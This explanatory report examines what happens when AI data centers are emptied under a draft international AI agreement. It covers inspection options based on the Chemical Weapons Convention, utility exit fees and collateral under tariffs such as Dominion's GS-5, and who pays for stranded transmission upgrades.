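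### Why an empty building still concerns inspectors

Once the chips are gone, the example site still has the power and cooling to run 200 MW of servers. Epoch AI reports that companies build the largest AI data centers, from empty land to operation, in under two years. Refilling an emptied site would skip most of that work.

A refilled site could break the draft's ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ operations within hours. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform that many operations in just under three hours, so the example site's 200,000 would need about an hour and a half.

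Refilling the site still requires chips, which inspectors would be tracking separately. It would also be hard to hide, because the site's location is public and satellites can detect the heat from running chips. Speed is therefore a greater worry than secrecy, because a government that quit the agreement and kept its chips could be running them at an emptied site within months.

Electricity readings are a cheap way to check whether chips have returned to an emptied site. The example site uses about 2 MW when idle. Installing another 1,000 H100s would add 1.5 MW, and a full refill would raise the reading a hundredfold. Scher and colleagues note that electricity data are less sensitive than most intelligence, so countries can share them more easily. They also propose inspecting any facility with unusually high consumption, including aluminum smelters. A factory that took over the example site's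 connection should therefore expect inspections too.

A buyer could not know how long the inspections would last, because Article V of the draft has no provision for ending monitoring once a data center is closed or converted. Article VI does have one for chip factories, whose monitoring ends once the Technical Body has satisfactorily overseen their closure or conversion.

### The rules for chemical weapons plants

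The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has procedures for closing plants and for putting them to peaceful use. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* gives the detailed rules.

Members had to close their plants within 90 days. They disconnected the production equipment, cut off its electricity, heating and cooling, kept people out except for agreed work, and blocked road and rail access for heavy transport. Staff could carry out routine safety repairs but could not replace process equipment. Inspectors then installed seals and other devices that would reveal a restart or a missing item. They could visit up to four times a year, normally with 48 hours' notice.

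After closing a plant, a government usually destroyed all of it, including ordinary buildings and equipment, within five or ten years depending on what the plant had made. The convention's main text, as published by Lewik, allows peaceful use only "in exceptional cases of compelling need". To convert a plant instead, a government had to justify the request and explain how its plan would prevent a standby weapons capability. It also had to destroy all specialized equipment and remove any building features that an ordinary chemical plant would not have. Conversion had to be finished within six years of the convention taking effect, with a separate deadline for countries that joined late.

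For ten years after certification, inspectors may enter a converted plant at any time, see every area and take samples. The government must also report each year on what the plant does. The OPCW's Executive Council then decides what monitoring should continue.

Fourteen countries declared 97 chemical weapons plants. OPCW (2018) reports that its head had certified 68 as destroyed and 23 as converted by the end of 2017. The remaining plants included three in Iraq and two in Syria, which had both joined the convention late. The United Nations says the work was completed at the end of 2018, with 74 plants destroyed and 23 converted. The converted plants were in five countries. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, confirms that every declared plant had been destroyed or converted as of August 2025.

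Monitoring has lasted longer than the ten years might suggest. Inspectors made nine visits to production plants in 2017. According to an undated page from NACWC, India's authority for the convention, seven of the 23 converted plants were still being monitored. The OPCW planned four inspections of converted plants in Libya and Iraq in 2023 but had to abandon them because neither country was safe enough (OPCW, 2024). The original lists were also incomplete, since Syria declared one more production plant in a later amendment.

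This record is good evidence that governments will accept intrusive inspections of a converted site for a decade or more. It is a poor basis for estimating how many data centers could be reused, because the convention made conversion an exception and only about a quarter of the plants were converted. An AI agreement could make conversion the normal outcome.

The convention's distinction between specialized and ordinary equipment is hard to apply to a data center. A nerve-agent plant has equipment that an ordinary factory would not need. An emptied AI site no longer has its most specialized equipment, the chips and the fast network between them. Of what remains, the liquid-cooling pipes and high-power racks are somewhat specialized, but ordinary data centers also use transformers, chillers and generators. A narrow definition of specialized equipment would leave the site almost ready for new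 chips, while a broad one would require the owner to destroy equipment that the next tenant needs.

### Sealing, dismantling or converting the example site

| Option | What inspectors would do | Main delay before AI chips could run again | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing | Check seals, cameras and power readings | Bringing in chips and restarting the plant | Keeps the site intact but earns nothing |
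| Partial dismantling | Confirm removal, then watch for replacements | Buying and installing the missing equipment | Recovers some resale value but loses many possible tenants |
| Inspected conversion | Visit the new user and check its equipment | Moving the new user out and refitting the halls | Earns income but must accept inspections |

Sealing is quick and easy to reverse. For the example site, it would mean locking open the switches that feed the server halls, sealing the doors and watching the loading docks. A refilled site could train a model so fast that four visits a year would be far too few without continuous power readings. Sealing makes most sense when the authorities expect to allow chips back within a few years. Until then, the owner pays for upkeep and the power contract.

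Partial dismantling gives inspectors more time to react. If the owner removed the site's pad-mounted transformers, current waiting times for new ones would delay refilling the site with chips by roughly 16 to 26 months, or less if many sites closed together and sold their transformers. Any new tenant would wait just as long for power. This option suits a site with no likely tenant, or a country that other members particularly distrust.

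Conversion has the best chance of reducing the stranded cost, because somebody starts paying for the site again. How hard the site is to inspect then depends on the tenant. Inspectors would easily notice rows of servers in a factory. In a hall full of ordinary cloud servers, they would have to check the machines themselves, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Some cloud customers may also refuse to keep data in a building that foreign inspectors can enter. An agreement could reduce that problem by letting inspectors count and identify the hardware without access to its data.

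The owner could also combine these methods. If a cloud company took half of the example site, inspectors could seal the other half, and the utility could disconnect the transformers serving the sealed half. The site could then draw only about 125 MW, which would limit how many chips could be put back and might free the rest of the connection for someone else.

The chemical weapons procedure would be too slow for most commercial tenants. Arranging an inspection could take up to 90 days, consultations after an objection another 90, and agreeing on inspection terms another 90. Together, these steps could delay conversion work by nine months, not counting time to write reports and schedule meetings. At the example site, nine months of upkeep would cost about $6–20 million, and the tenant might go elsewhere. An AI agreement could avoid much of this delay by approving common uses in advance, with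 standard inspection terms that an owner could show to tenants before the chips were removed.

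## What the operator still owes the utility

A sealed site uses almost no electricity, but its operator may still owe the utility hundreds of millions of dollars. The amount depends on a few contract clauses and on when the operator signed. Utilities usually bill a large customer an energy charge for the megawatt-hours it uses and a demand charge for the wires and power plants that stand ready to serve it. The demand charge depends on the customer's highest draw in the month, in kilowatts (kW). Under a traditional contract, both charges fall when the chips are removed, and other customers have to pay for the wires and power plants.

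Under a large-load tariff, the operator still owes most of the demand charge after the chips are removed. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) ranks these tariffs as the strongest tool states have to protect themselves when a large customer never arrives, shuts down or moves away. CoBank's *Rate design* finds that recent ones typically include long contracts, minimum bills, and rules on collateral and exit.

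### The clauses of Dominion's tariff

Dominion Energy serves about 450 data centers in Virginia, the world's largest data-center market. Its new customer class for large loads, GS-5, starts on January 1, 2027, so no one has paid its exit fee yet. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) sets the terms for the class.

GS-5 covers customers that reserve or draw at least 25 MW at one site and have a load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) of at least 75%. Most AI data centers would probably qualify, though one with very uneven use might not.

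The contract lasts 14 years, of which up to four can be a ramp-up period, when the customer adds at least 20% of its contracted capacity each year. A ramp-up suits an operator whose chips arrive in batches, but it shifts payments towards the end of the contract. If the example site had ramped up through 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its capacity, with its minimum bill rising in step, the operator would have paid only two full years' worth of minimum charges by the time the chips were removed after year 4.

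Each month the customer pays demand charges on its actual demand or on a minimum, whichever is higher. The minimum is 85% of contracted capacity for delivery (transmission and distribution) and 60% for generation. The example site, with 250 MW of contracted capacity, therefore pays for at least 212.5 MW of delivery and 150 MW of generation. Most new customers must pay the generation minimum even if they buy electricity from a competing supplier, because Dominion has to build power plants years before it knows which supplier they will choose. The commission allows an exemption for planned maintenance, but it is unlikely to cover an emptied site.

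A customer can give up 20% of its contracted capacity at no cost, and a further 30% if another customer agrees to take it. Each reduction requires 36 months' notice. Giving notice does not release the customer from the rest of the contract.

If the customer stops operating or defaults, it owes an exit fee equal to the minimum charges for the remaining years, adjusted for any capacity another customer has taken over. It can also transfer the whole contract to a successor that accepts the existing terms.

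The customer secures these payments with collateral of $1.5 million per MW, as cash, a letter of credit or a third party's guarantee. A customer with good credit may post up to 70% less, and Dominion releases one-fourteenth of the collateral each year. Compute Law Blog's *Virginia PJM market and Dominion power service for AI data centers* instead gives the collateral as up to 60% of total minimum charges, a percentage that does not appear in the commission's order.

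### How common these clauses are

GS-5 is stricter than most tariffs. The counts below, of protective clauses in 65 state-level tariffs, come from *Large Energy Users Want Power*, an article by the energy nonprofit RMI that was online by December 2025.

| Clause | Tariffs that include it, out of 65 | GS-5 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contract length | 22 | 14 years |
| Ramp-up period | 22 | Up to 4 of the 14 years |
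| Minimum demand charge | 24 | 85% for delivery, 60% for generation |
| Transfer of capacity to another customer | 12 | 30%, or the whole contract |
| Exit fee | 31 | All remaining minimum charges |
| Collateral | 37 | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% for good credit |

Fewer than half of the tariffs RMI counted had an exit fee, and just over a third had a minimum demand charge. The share of data-center load that these clauses cover could be quite different, because RMI counted tariffs rather than megawatts. RMI also found that longer contracts had become more common in recent proposals.

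*Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs (DELTa)* (Lindemann, 2026) tracks large-load tariffs across the United States and summarizes two that regulators have approved in Ohio and Missouri. AEP Ohio's tariff applies to data centers above 25 MW and sets a 12-year term, including a four-year ramp-up, and a minimum of 85%. According to RMI, a customer can leave after five years if it gives three years' notice and pays a fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges.

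Ameren Missouri's tariff applies to customers of 75 MW or more. Its minimum term is also 12 years, but an optional five-year ramp-up could extend a customer's commitment to 17. An order after year 4 would then leave 13 years to run, compared with ten under GS-5. Customers can give up 20% of their capacity, or pay a fee to give up more. If they leave early, they owe both an exit fee and an early-termination fee. A customer that doesn't want to renew must give 36 months' notice.

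### The example site's bill under GS-5

The commission set the percentages in its order but told Dominion to file the prices at least 45 days before GS-5 starts. The calculations here assume monthly charges of $8 per kW for delivery and $13.50 per kW for generation, which are not Dominion's filed prices.

They are consistent with the two descriptions of the collateral, however. If $1.5 million per MW is 60% of the minimum charges, those charges come to $2.5 million per MW over 14 years, or $14.88 a month for each kW of contracted capacity. The assumed prices give almost the same figure:

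*85% × $8 + 60% × $13.50 = $14.90*

At these prices, the example site's minimum charges are:

*delivery: 212,500 kW × $8 × 12 months = $20.4 million a year*

*generation: 150,000 kW × $13.50 × 12 months = $24.3 million a year*

The total is $44.7 million a year, or $447 million over the remaining ten years. A $1 increase in the delivery price would add $25.5 million to the ten-year bill, and a $1 increase in the generation price would add $18 million.

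The minimum charges are less than the utility expected to collect. If the running site's demand had peaked at 240 MW every month, its demand charges would have been about $62 million a year. The minimum charges cover 72% of that.

An operator would probably do better to keep the contract than to leave at once. The order lists no discount for early payment, so the exit fee could be the full $447 million, due immediately. Paying the same charges over ten years would cost $314 million in present value, at a 7% discount rate. The operator could also use its right to reduce capacity. The table's figures apply if the operator gives notice when the chips are removed and the two notice periods can run together.

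| What the operator does | Total paid | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at once and pays the full exit fee | $447 million | $447 million |
| Keeps the contract and pays the minimum | $447 million | $314 million |
| Also gives up 20% of capacity after three years | $384 million | $275 million |
| Also finds another customer for 30% | $291 million | $216 million |

Even in the cheapest of these cases, the operator pays $134 million in the first three years, before any reduction takes effect. It could avoid paying the rest only by finding another company to take over the entire contract. It is also unclear whether a sealed site that draws 2 MW has "ceased operations", so an operator waiting for chips to return would want that settled before it shut down its servers.

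A tenant could cover much of the cost without taking over the contract. If a cloud company used half of the example site and drew 125 MW, it would pay about $32 million a year in demand charges at the same prices. The operator would have to add about $12 million to reach the minimum.

Under GS-5, an operator that dismantled the site and sold its generators and transformers would still owe the utility, because the exit fee is at least as much as the cost of staying. That is a reason to keep the site intact and look for a tenant while waiting for AI chips to return.

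### The bill in Ohio and under older contracts

Ohio customers buy electricity from competing suppliers, so AEP Ohio's minimum charges cover delivery only. If the example site had signed that tariff, eight years of its 12-year contract would remain after year 4. Suppose the operator gives notice as soon as the chips leave. It pays three more years of minimum charges, then a fee worth another three:

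*$20.4 million × 6 years = $122 million*

If AEP Ohio accepts notice only after year 5, the operator instead pays for seven years, which comes to $143 million. Both figures assume a delivery price of $8. Delivery alone would cost $204 million under GS-5, so Dominion's customers would still owe more. The Ohio operator may also owe its electricity supplier a large sum under a separate contract.

Older contracts may protect the utility far less. Some tariffs base the minimum bill partly on a customer's past peak. Indiana Michigan Power, for example, bills for 80% of contracted capacity or 80% of the highest demand in the previous 11 months, whichever is greater. If the example site's contract used only the past-peak minimum, the operator would pay for up to 192 MW for 11 months, until the last busy month dropped out of the calculation. The utility would collect about $45 million for delivery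 and generation combined.

If the contract sets no minimum, the operator would pay only for what the idle site draws. At 2 MW, the demand charges would be about $0.5 million a year, or $5 million over ten years. The operator could avoid even these charges by disconnecting. For the same site, it could therefore owe $447 million or almost nothing, depending on which contract it had signed.

### How much the collateral covers

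An exit fee protects the utility only if someone can pay it. The example site's operator would first post $375 million in collateral. After four years, Dominion would hold ten-fourteenths of that, or $268 million, but only $80 million with the largest credit reduction. The Ohio row below uses the range RMI describes as common for collateral, 12 to 24 months of charges, rather than AEP Ohio's own terms.

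| Contract | Owed after year 4 | Collateral still held | Depends on the operator's solvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-5, full collateral | $447 million | $268 million | $179 million |
| GS-5, largest credit reduction | $447 million | $80 million | $367 million |
| AEP Ohio terms, typical collateral | $122 million | $20–41 million | $82–102 million |
| Older contract with no minimum or collateral | $0–5 million | $0 | $0–5 million |

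The utility therefore holds the least collateral from the customers it considers safest. The consultancy E3 broadly agrees with this approach. In *Balancing Risk and Growth* (2025), it argues that many collateral rules suit smaller or riskier customers and don't account for the financial strength behind large data centers, which usually have wealthy sponsors and long-term contracts.

This argument is reasonable for an ordinary closure, since a large technology company could pay $447 million for one failed site. But a consolidation order could empty several of the company's sites at once, while the same agreement banned the training runs it had hoped to profit from. The company's guarantee would lose value just when the utility needed it. If ten sites like this one closed in Dominion's territory, between $1.8 billion and $3.7 billion would depend on the operators' ability to pay.

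The form of the collateral matters as well as the amount. A bank has to honor a letter of credit even if the operator is bankrupt, whereas a parent company's guarantee depends on the parent's ability to pay. The utility may not have a parent guarantee at all if the company that signed was set up to own a single data center and has few other assets. AEP Ohio's tariff addresses this by counting a financial sponsor that co-signs the agreement as part of the customer.

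Regulators could also set stricter conditions for reducing collateral. A Maryland bill that died in committee in 2025 would have required collateral equal to half the minimum charges for the full term. It would have allowed a waiver only for customers with a credit rating of at least A– or its equivalent and liquid assets of more than ten times the collateral. At the assumed prices, half the example site's minimum charges over 14 years would be $313 million, so the operator would need more than $3 billion in liquid assets to qualify for the waiver.

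### Customers who signed too early

Virginia's rules treat data centers very differently depending on when they connected:

| When the customer connected | Minimum demand charges | 14-year term, exit fee and collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | No | No |
| From 2016 to the end of 2026 | Yes, from 2027 | No |
| From 2027, under a new service agreement | Yes | Yes |

Those in the middle group must pay the minimum while they remain customers, but their older agreements determine how soon they can leave. The commission also let existing customers reduce their contracted capacity once, without penalty, before the new terms begin. Some of those already buying from a competing supplier are exempt from the generation minimum.

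Nearly all of the data centers running in Virginia today are therefore outside the strictest rules, though most future ones should fall under them. According to Compute Law Blog, a developer signs its final service agreement within a year of when it expects to receive power, so a site due to connect in 2028 or later would normally sign after GS-5 begins. If the developer cancels before signing, it must reimburse all of Dominion's construction costs. Ratepayers could therefore be better protected from the costs of an unfinished site than from those of a site that has run for ten years.

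### Costs that the minimum charges miss

Most of the $447 million would pay for power plants, shared transmission lines, taxes and the utility's return, rather than the $100 million of lines and substation equipment that the utility built for the example site. At the normal rate of depreciation, the utility would still have $65 million of that equipment's cost to recover when the contract ended. The Virginia commission has not decided how exit fees should count in future rates, so it could still apply more of the money to the $65 million.

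Longer contracts would help, but even the longest minimum term RMI found, 20 years, is about half the life of the equipment and would leave $50 million of the original $100 million unrecovered. In Pennsylvania, commission staff have proposed a model tariff with a much shorter minimum term of five years, along with an 80% minimum charge and fees for leaving early.

The commission also excluded PJM capacity expense, one of the costs of keeping power plants available, from GS-5's minimum generation charge. Dominion buys much of its capacity through PJM, the regional electricity market, which holds its main auctions about three years ahead. The price in the 2027–28 auction was $333.44 per MW per day, or about $30 million a year for 250 MW. If the example site emptied soon after an auction, other customers would probably have to cover its share until later auctions reflected the lower demand.

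The prices themselves may be too low. RMI warns that a minimum bill gives weak protection if the demand charge does not reflect the cost of serving the customer. A study for 2024 found that Dominion earned a 3.01% return on its transmission investment from the customers who will make up GS-5, compared with 22.41% from the remaining customers in their old class. The 85% minimum could therefore be based on an inadequate price. The commission has since ordered Dominion to develop a way to charge data centers directly for transmission costs, according to News From The States' *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026). Such a charge could raise the cost of leaving.

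### A 120-day order and three years' notice

The 36-month notice gives a utility time to delay new equipment or find another customer. The draft agreement's 120-day deadline would remove nearly all of that time. The operator's payments would continue, but the utility might already have ordered transformers for growth that would no longer happen.

A government could ask utilities to waive the notice period. At the example site, the operator would then save about $24 million by giving up 20% of its capacity on day 120. The utility would lose the same amount, and some of the loss would probably reach ratepayers.

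The right to transfer capacity would also be worth less after a general order. Dominion had requests for 70 GW of new large connections in February 2026, so one operator with 75 MW to transfer should easily find someone to take it. But an order that emptied many sites would shrink that queue, and every affected operator would be offering capacity at the same time.

Large technology companies also made a voluntary ratepayer pledge at the White House in 2026, promising to pay for the power their data centers need. Whatever the pledge implies about leaving early, it is political, and a utility probably could not sue to enforce it. The utility would have to rely on the tariff and the service agreement.

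A government order might excuse the operator from its obligations under some of those agreements, depending on their wording and the applicable law. Maryland's failed bill would have partly addressed this by making minimum charges payable even if service was curtailed, suspended or terminated. Such a clause would strengthen the utility's claim, but the operator might then ask the government to pay the charges.

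## Who pays for transmission upgrades when the load leaves

The operator's contract is with one utility, but large data centers lead utilities to expand the transmission grid of a whole region. Once the contract ends, the remaining customers must cover the operator's share of the grid's cost.

### Connections and network upgrades

A direct connection links one customer to the grid, usually through a substation and a short line. A network upgrade adds capacity to the shared grid, such as a second circuit between two cities. If the example site emptied, its direct connection would carry almost nothing. A network upgrade that the utility built because of the site might still relieve congestion or help when another line failed, though perhaps not by enough to justify its cost.

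A direct connection can be small. The *Dominion Local Plan* (2026) from PJM, which plans its region's grid as well as running the market, includes a new substation called Alto for one data-center customer in Stafford County, Virginia. Dominion will cut two existing lines and extend them about 0.3 miles to reach the substation. Dominion expects the load to grow from 26 MW in the first summer to 214 MW in summer 2029, close to the size of the example site.

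Other projects are harder to classify. PJM's *TEAC* (2026) lists a third and fourth transformer at the Barrister substation to serve 290 MW of data-center load. It also lists a new customer substation at Quantico, beside a line that Dominion is already converting from 115 to 230 kV under a separate project. The new substation has an obvious user, but the line is part of the shared grid.

Most of the risk to households lies in the shared grid and the power plants. Customers connected at transmission voltage generally pay nothing towards the lower-voltage wires in residential streets (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*), so their departure doesn't change that part of a household's bill.

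### From a planning study to a household bill

A network upgrade starts with a study of whether the grid would still meet reliability standards with the new load. The board of PJM, a regional grid operator, approves "baseline" projects, which the regional grid needs. PJM reviews but does not approve "supplemental" projects, which utilities propose and which include many customer connections.

Once a line is in service, its owner recovers the cost through transmission rates regulated by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The grid operator divides these costs among utilities. Some are charged only to the zone where the line is, and others are spread across the region, often by each zone's share of peak demand. If a zone with 20,000 MW of a region's 150,000 MW peak lost 5,000 MW of data-center demand, its share of the regional costs would fall from 13.3% to 10.3%. Customers in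 the other zones would pay the difference, even if their states had never hosted the data centers.

Each utility then passes its transmission costs on to retail customers, and the state commission decides how much each class of customer pays. Xie and colleagues write the division as:

*RR(c,y) = Σₖ α(c,k,y) × C(k,y)*

Here *RR(c,y)* is the revenue the utility must collect from customer class *c* in year *y*. *C(k,y)* is the total cost that year in category *k*, such as transmission or distribution. The allocator *α(c,k,y)* is the class's share of that cost, and Σₖ adds up the results for all categories. Within each category, the shares of all classes must add up to 1, so if one class's share falls, the combined share of the others must rise.

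For transmission, a class's share of costs usually depends on how much power it draws when the whole system peaks. Dominion uses the 12 monthly peaks. Suppose the example site draws 240 MW at each of the first six peaks and 2 MW at the other six because its chips were removed mid-year. Its average is 121 MW, so an allocation based on that year would still count half of the lost load. Other customers would see the full effect a year later.

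### The arithmetic of departing load

An invented system has $2 billion of yearly transmission cost and a peak of 20,000 MW, which is 20 million kW. Its customers therefore pay $100 a year for each kW they draw at the peak. If some of the load leaves and the cost stays the same, the new charge is:

*yearly transmission cost ÷ (old peak − departed load)*

The last column of the table is for a household that draws 2 kW at the peak.

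| Load that leaves | Remaining peak | Yearly charge per kW | Household's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 MW | $100.00 | $200.00 |
| 250 MW | 19,750 MW | $101.27 | $202.53 |
| 5,000 MW | 15,000 MW | $133.33 | $266.67 |

Losing one site the size of the example costs this household about $2.50 a year. Losing twenty costs it almost $67 a year, more than twenty times as much, because each departure leaves fewer customers to share the cost of the next.

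When utilities divide transmission costs by share of peak demand, the remaining customers pay more after a large load leaves. Suppose the grid costs $2 billion and has a peak of 20,000 MW, with households and small businesses accounting for 12,000 MW and large customers for 8,000 MW. Households and small businesses pay 60% of the cost, or $1.2 billion. After 5,000 MW of large load leaves, they account for 12,000 MW of a 15,000 MW peak, so they pay 80%, or $1.6 billion, for the same grid.

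The example leaves out the minimum bills that departing operators may still owe. If the operators of all 5,000 MW kept paying for 85% of their former demand, the charge for everyone else would be only $103.90 until those contracts ended. The example also leaves out new customers, who would lower the charge, and projects the utility could cancel because they were no longer needed. The increase applies only to transmission, which is one part of an electricity bill.

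The $2 billion cost of the grid would also fall over time if new investment slowed, because depreciation would shrink the rate base. If yearly transmission cost fell by 3% a year, the charge would take more than nine years to return to $100. It would have fallen to about $75 by then if the load had stayed, so customers would still be worse off.

### Virginia's up-front payments

A utility can avoid part of this problem by asking a new customer to pay for its connection before construction, through a contribution in aid of construction (CIAC). On July 31, 2026, the Virginia commission ordered Dominion to make these payments mandatory for the substations and lines that connect new large loads to the bulk grid, as Utility Dive reported. The payments would also apply to existing customers that expand. Amazon opposed mandatory assignment of these costs directly to customers, and Google wanted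 the payments to be voluntary.

The customer may pay only part of the cost. According to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*, Dominion must subtract the transmission charges it expects the customer to pay later from the cost of the connection. If a connection costs $100 million and the expected charges are $70 million, the customer pays $30 million up front. Governor Abigail Spanberger went further than the commission when she said that data centers would pay "the full cost" of the transmission they require.

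The credit for future charges puts other customers at risk if a load leaves early. If the $70 million was due in equal amounts over 14 years, $50 million would still be outstanding when the chips were removed after year 4. The operator's minimum bill would probably cover most of this, if the operator could pay. But its transmission charges are also supposed to contribute to the shared grid, and money that goes toward the $50 million can't also do that. A full up-front payment would protect other customers better.

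The rule applies only to new or expanding loads, so it would not recover money already spent on existing sites. One example is the Haymarket line in northern Virginia. Dominion acknowledged that it needed the line only for a single data center, according to Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission* (2026).

The order had a more immediate effect on how Dominion divides its existing transmission costs. Dominion was seeking about $1.5 billion, and its original proposal would have added $2.90 a month to a typical household's bill. The commission's revised method cut that increase to $0.94. It factors large customers' 85% minimum charge into each customer class's share of the peak, which lowers the residential share by up to 2.84% and raises the share of an existing class of large customers by up to 4.33%. After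 an order to remove the chips, the method would probably keep more of the cost with large customers while their minimum bills continued.

Dominion's detailed policy was due within 90 days of the order. In September, Microsoft was keeping open the option of a challenge and had until November to appeal formally (DiGangi, 2026, *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*).

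### The "but for" test and its limits

Virginia will charge a customer directly for dedicated equipment that the utility would not have built but for that customer. Pennsylvania's proposed model tariff also uses a "but for" test. The test works well for a line that ends at one data center, but less well when several customers use up capacity on the same grid.

Suppose the existing grid has room for 600 MW more, and four data centers of 250 MW each want to connect. Together they need 1,000 MW, so the utility builds a new line. If any one of them dropped out, the other three would still need 750 MW, and the utility would still build the line. No single customer is therefore the "but for" cause of the line, although the four together are. If the utility studies the requests one at a time, the first two fit and the third triggers the entire cost of the line. The fourth then connects without triggering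 another upgrade, if the new line is big enough.

The same problem appears when the sites close. If one of the four data centers leaves, the other three still need the new line. If two leave, the old grid could have carried the remaining 500 MW, so the line no longer serves its original purpose. Authorities that choose sites one by one could therefore strand the line while concluding that each closure strands nothing.

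The Virginia commission has left most of these cases open. According to News From The States, it acknowledged that the new policy might not cover some reliability upgrades that large loads appear to cause directly. It may extend the up-front payments to some shared upgrades, assign part of their cost to the GS-5 class as a whole, or do neither. Charging the whole class would avoid the need to identify a single cause for each upgrade, but if most of its members lost their chips at once, few customers would be left to pay.

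Virginia's Deputy Chief Energy Officer, Louise White, wanted the commission to also assign the cost of network upgrades directly. The data-center industry opposed this, and its representatives say it already pays the transmission costs the commission allocates to it. Xie and colleagues note that such disputes are hard to settle because an expansion for one customer can benefit others, and nobody can be certain what the utility would have built anyway.

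### What federal regulators have decided

FERC has not yet settled who pays for network upgrades when a large load leaves. In June 2026 it ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or propose changes. The orders do not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). FERC gave the operators 60 days to respond and later extended the deadline to mid-November (Howland, 2026).

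FERC found that it has exclusive jurisdiction over interstate transmission service on behalf of large loads, including the studies that determine which network upgrades they need (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions*, 2026). In its summary of the orders, FERC leaves it to the states to prevent cost shifting among retail customers. FERC can therefore stop one utility from passing a data center's costs to another utility, but a state commission decides whether households served by the first utility pay those costs.

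In the PJM order, FERC pointed to the lack of a standard cost recovery agreement that would make large customers bear the costs and risks of the upgrades they need. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes this as part of FERC's concern about cost shifting. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) reports Commissioner Chang's warning that individually negotiated contracts may not be enough.

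A standard agreement would probably do little for sites already running, because FERC said it did not intend to disrupt existing agreements. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order failed to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

FERC's firmer decisions are mostly about connecting new loads. In January 2026 it approved special studies for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, another regional grid. In October it rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large loads that had no matching new generation (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory.

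Five grid operators proposed changes in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in one year-long review. Other operators focused on customers that bring their own generating capacity, flexible loads, and cost transparency (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

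### Lines that nobody finishes

A removal order would also affect lines still under construction. A finished line normally stays in the rate base even if it carries less power than planned. But the grid operator may decide that the region no longer needs an unfinished line, and the developer will want its money back.

Under FERC's Order No. 679, issued in 2006, a developer can ask in advance for the right to recover all of its prudent spending if it has to abandon a line for reasons beyond its control. A developer with this approval must still file again after a cancellation and show that its spending was prudent. Without the approval, FERC's usual policy has been to split the loss equally between customers and shareholders. A treaty that removed the expected load would probably count as a reason beyond the developer's control.

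The best-known case is the Potomac-Appalachian Transmission Highline, or PATH, a 765-kilovolt line of about 275 miles from West Virginia to Maryland. PJM approved it in 2007. Demand forecasts then fell, and PJM canceled the line in 2012, before construction had begun. The developers asked to recover about $121 million from customers over five years, in addition to the return on the project's spending that customers had already been paying. Legal disputes continued for another decade, partly over about $6 million that the developers had spent on public relations and advocacy.

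Canceling PATH cost relatively little because most of the money went to planning, land and legal work. Canceling a line halfway through construction could cost far more. If utilities in the invented system spent $1 billion on lines they then abandoned, and recovered that money over five years without a return, customers would owe another $200 million a year. After 5,000 MW of load has left, that would add $13.33 per kW to the $133.33 the remaining customers already pay.

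If a utility has spent $600 million on a $1 billion line, customers may owe that money whether or not the utility finishes the line. Finishing it makes sense only if its benefits to the remaining customers are worth more than the other $400 million. A government planning a consolidation could reduce these losses by telling grid planners early which sites will close, since each month of construction adds to the amount customers may owe.

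### The dispute over past subsidies

People disagree about whether households already pay some of the costs of data centers. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, May 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found no quantitative evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. Beer, Chan and colleagues work at E3, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review.

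Some studies compare what a group of customers pays with what it costs to serve them. In a study for Virginia's legislature, E3 found no past or present shift of costs from data centers to households. In another study, E3 estimated that Amazon sites in four utility territories each paid an average of $3.4 million more than they cost to serve.

Other studies compare electricity prices across places. Texas and Virginia had some of the largest increases in load and some of the smallest increases in rates, while rates rose most in states such as California and New York, where load fell. This is weak evidence about data centers, because wildfire spending, fuel prices and state policies also differ between states. A working paper from Georgia Tech compared counties and found a small average increase in rates after the first data center arrived. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found no clear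 link between load growth and higher rates, except in PJM, which includes the largest data-center market.

Critics in Virginia mostly point to the costs of particular projects. An expert for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, identified billions of dollars of transmission projects that served only data centers but whose costs Dominion spread across all customer classes. Andrew Major, an attorney for the Virginia commission, said new large loads benefited from "glaring cross-class subsidization" whichever allocation method the commission chose (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*).

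These findings conflict less than they appear to. A cost-of-service study usually starts from the official cost allocation. If the rules spread the cost of a data center's $50 million line across all customers, the study assigns only part of that cost to the data center. A critic who assigns it the whole cost will find a subsidy in the same accounts. Most of the studies that Beer and colleagues reviewed also use historical data, while the dispute in Virginia is largely about a recent surge in construction and the loads expected to follow.

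Beer and colleagues' conclusion is still too broad for transmission in Virginia. Dominion earned a very low return in 2024 from the customers who will form the GS-5 rate class, which suggests that those customers paid too little for transmission, although part of the shortfall probably fell on other large customers rather than households. The review does acknowledge that many studies show only correlation and that the risk of cost shifting is real.

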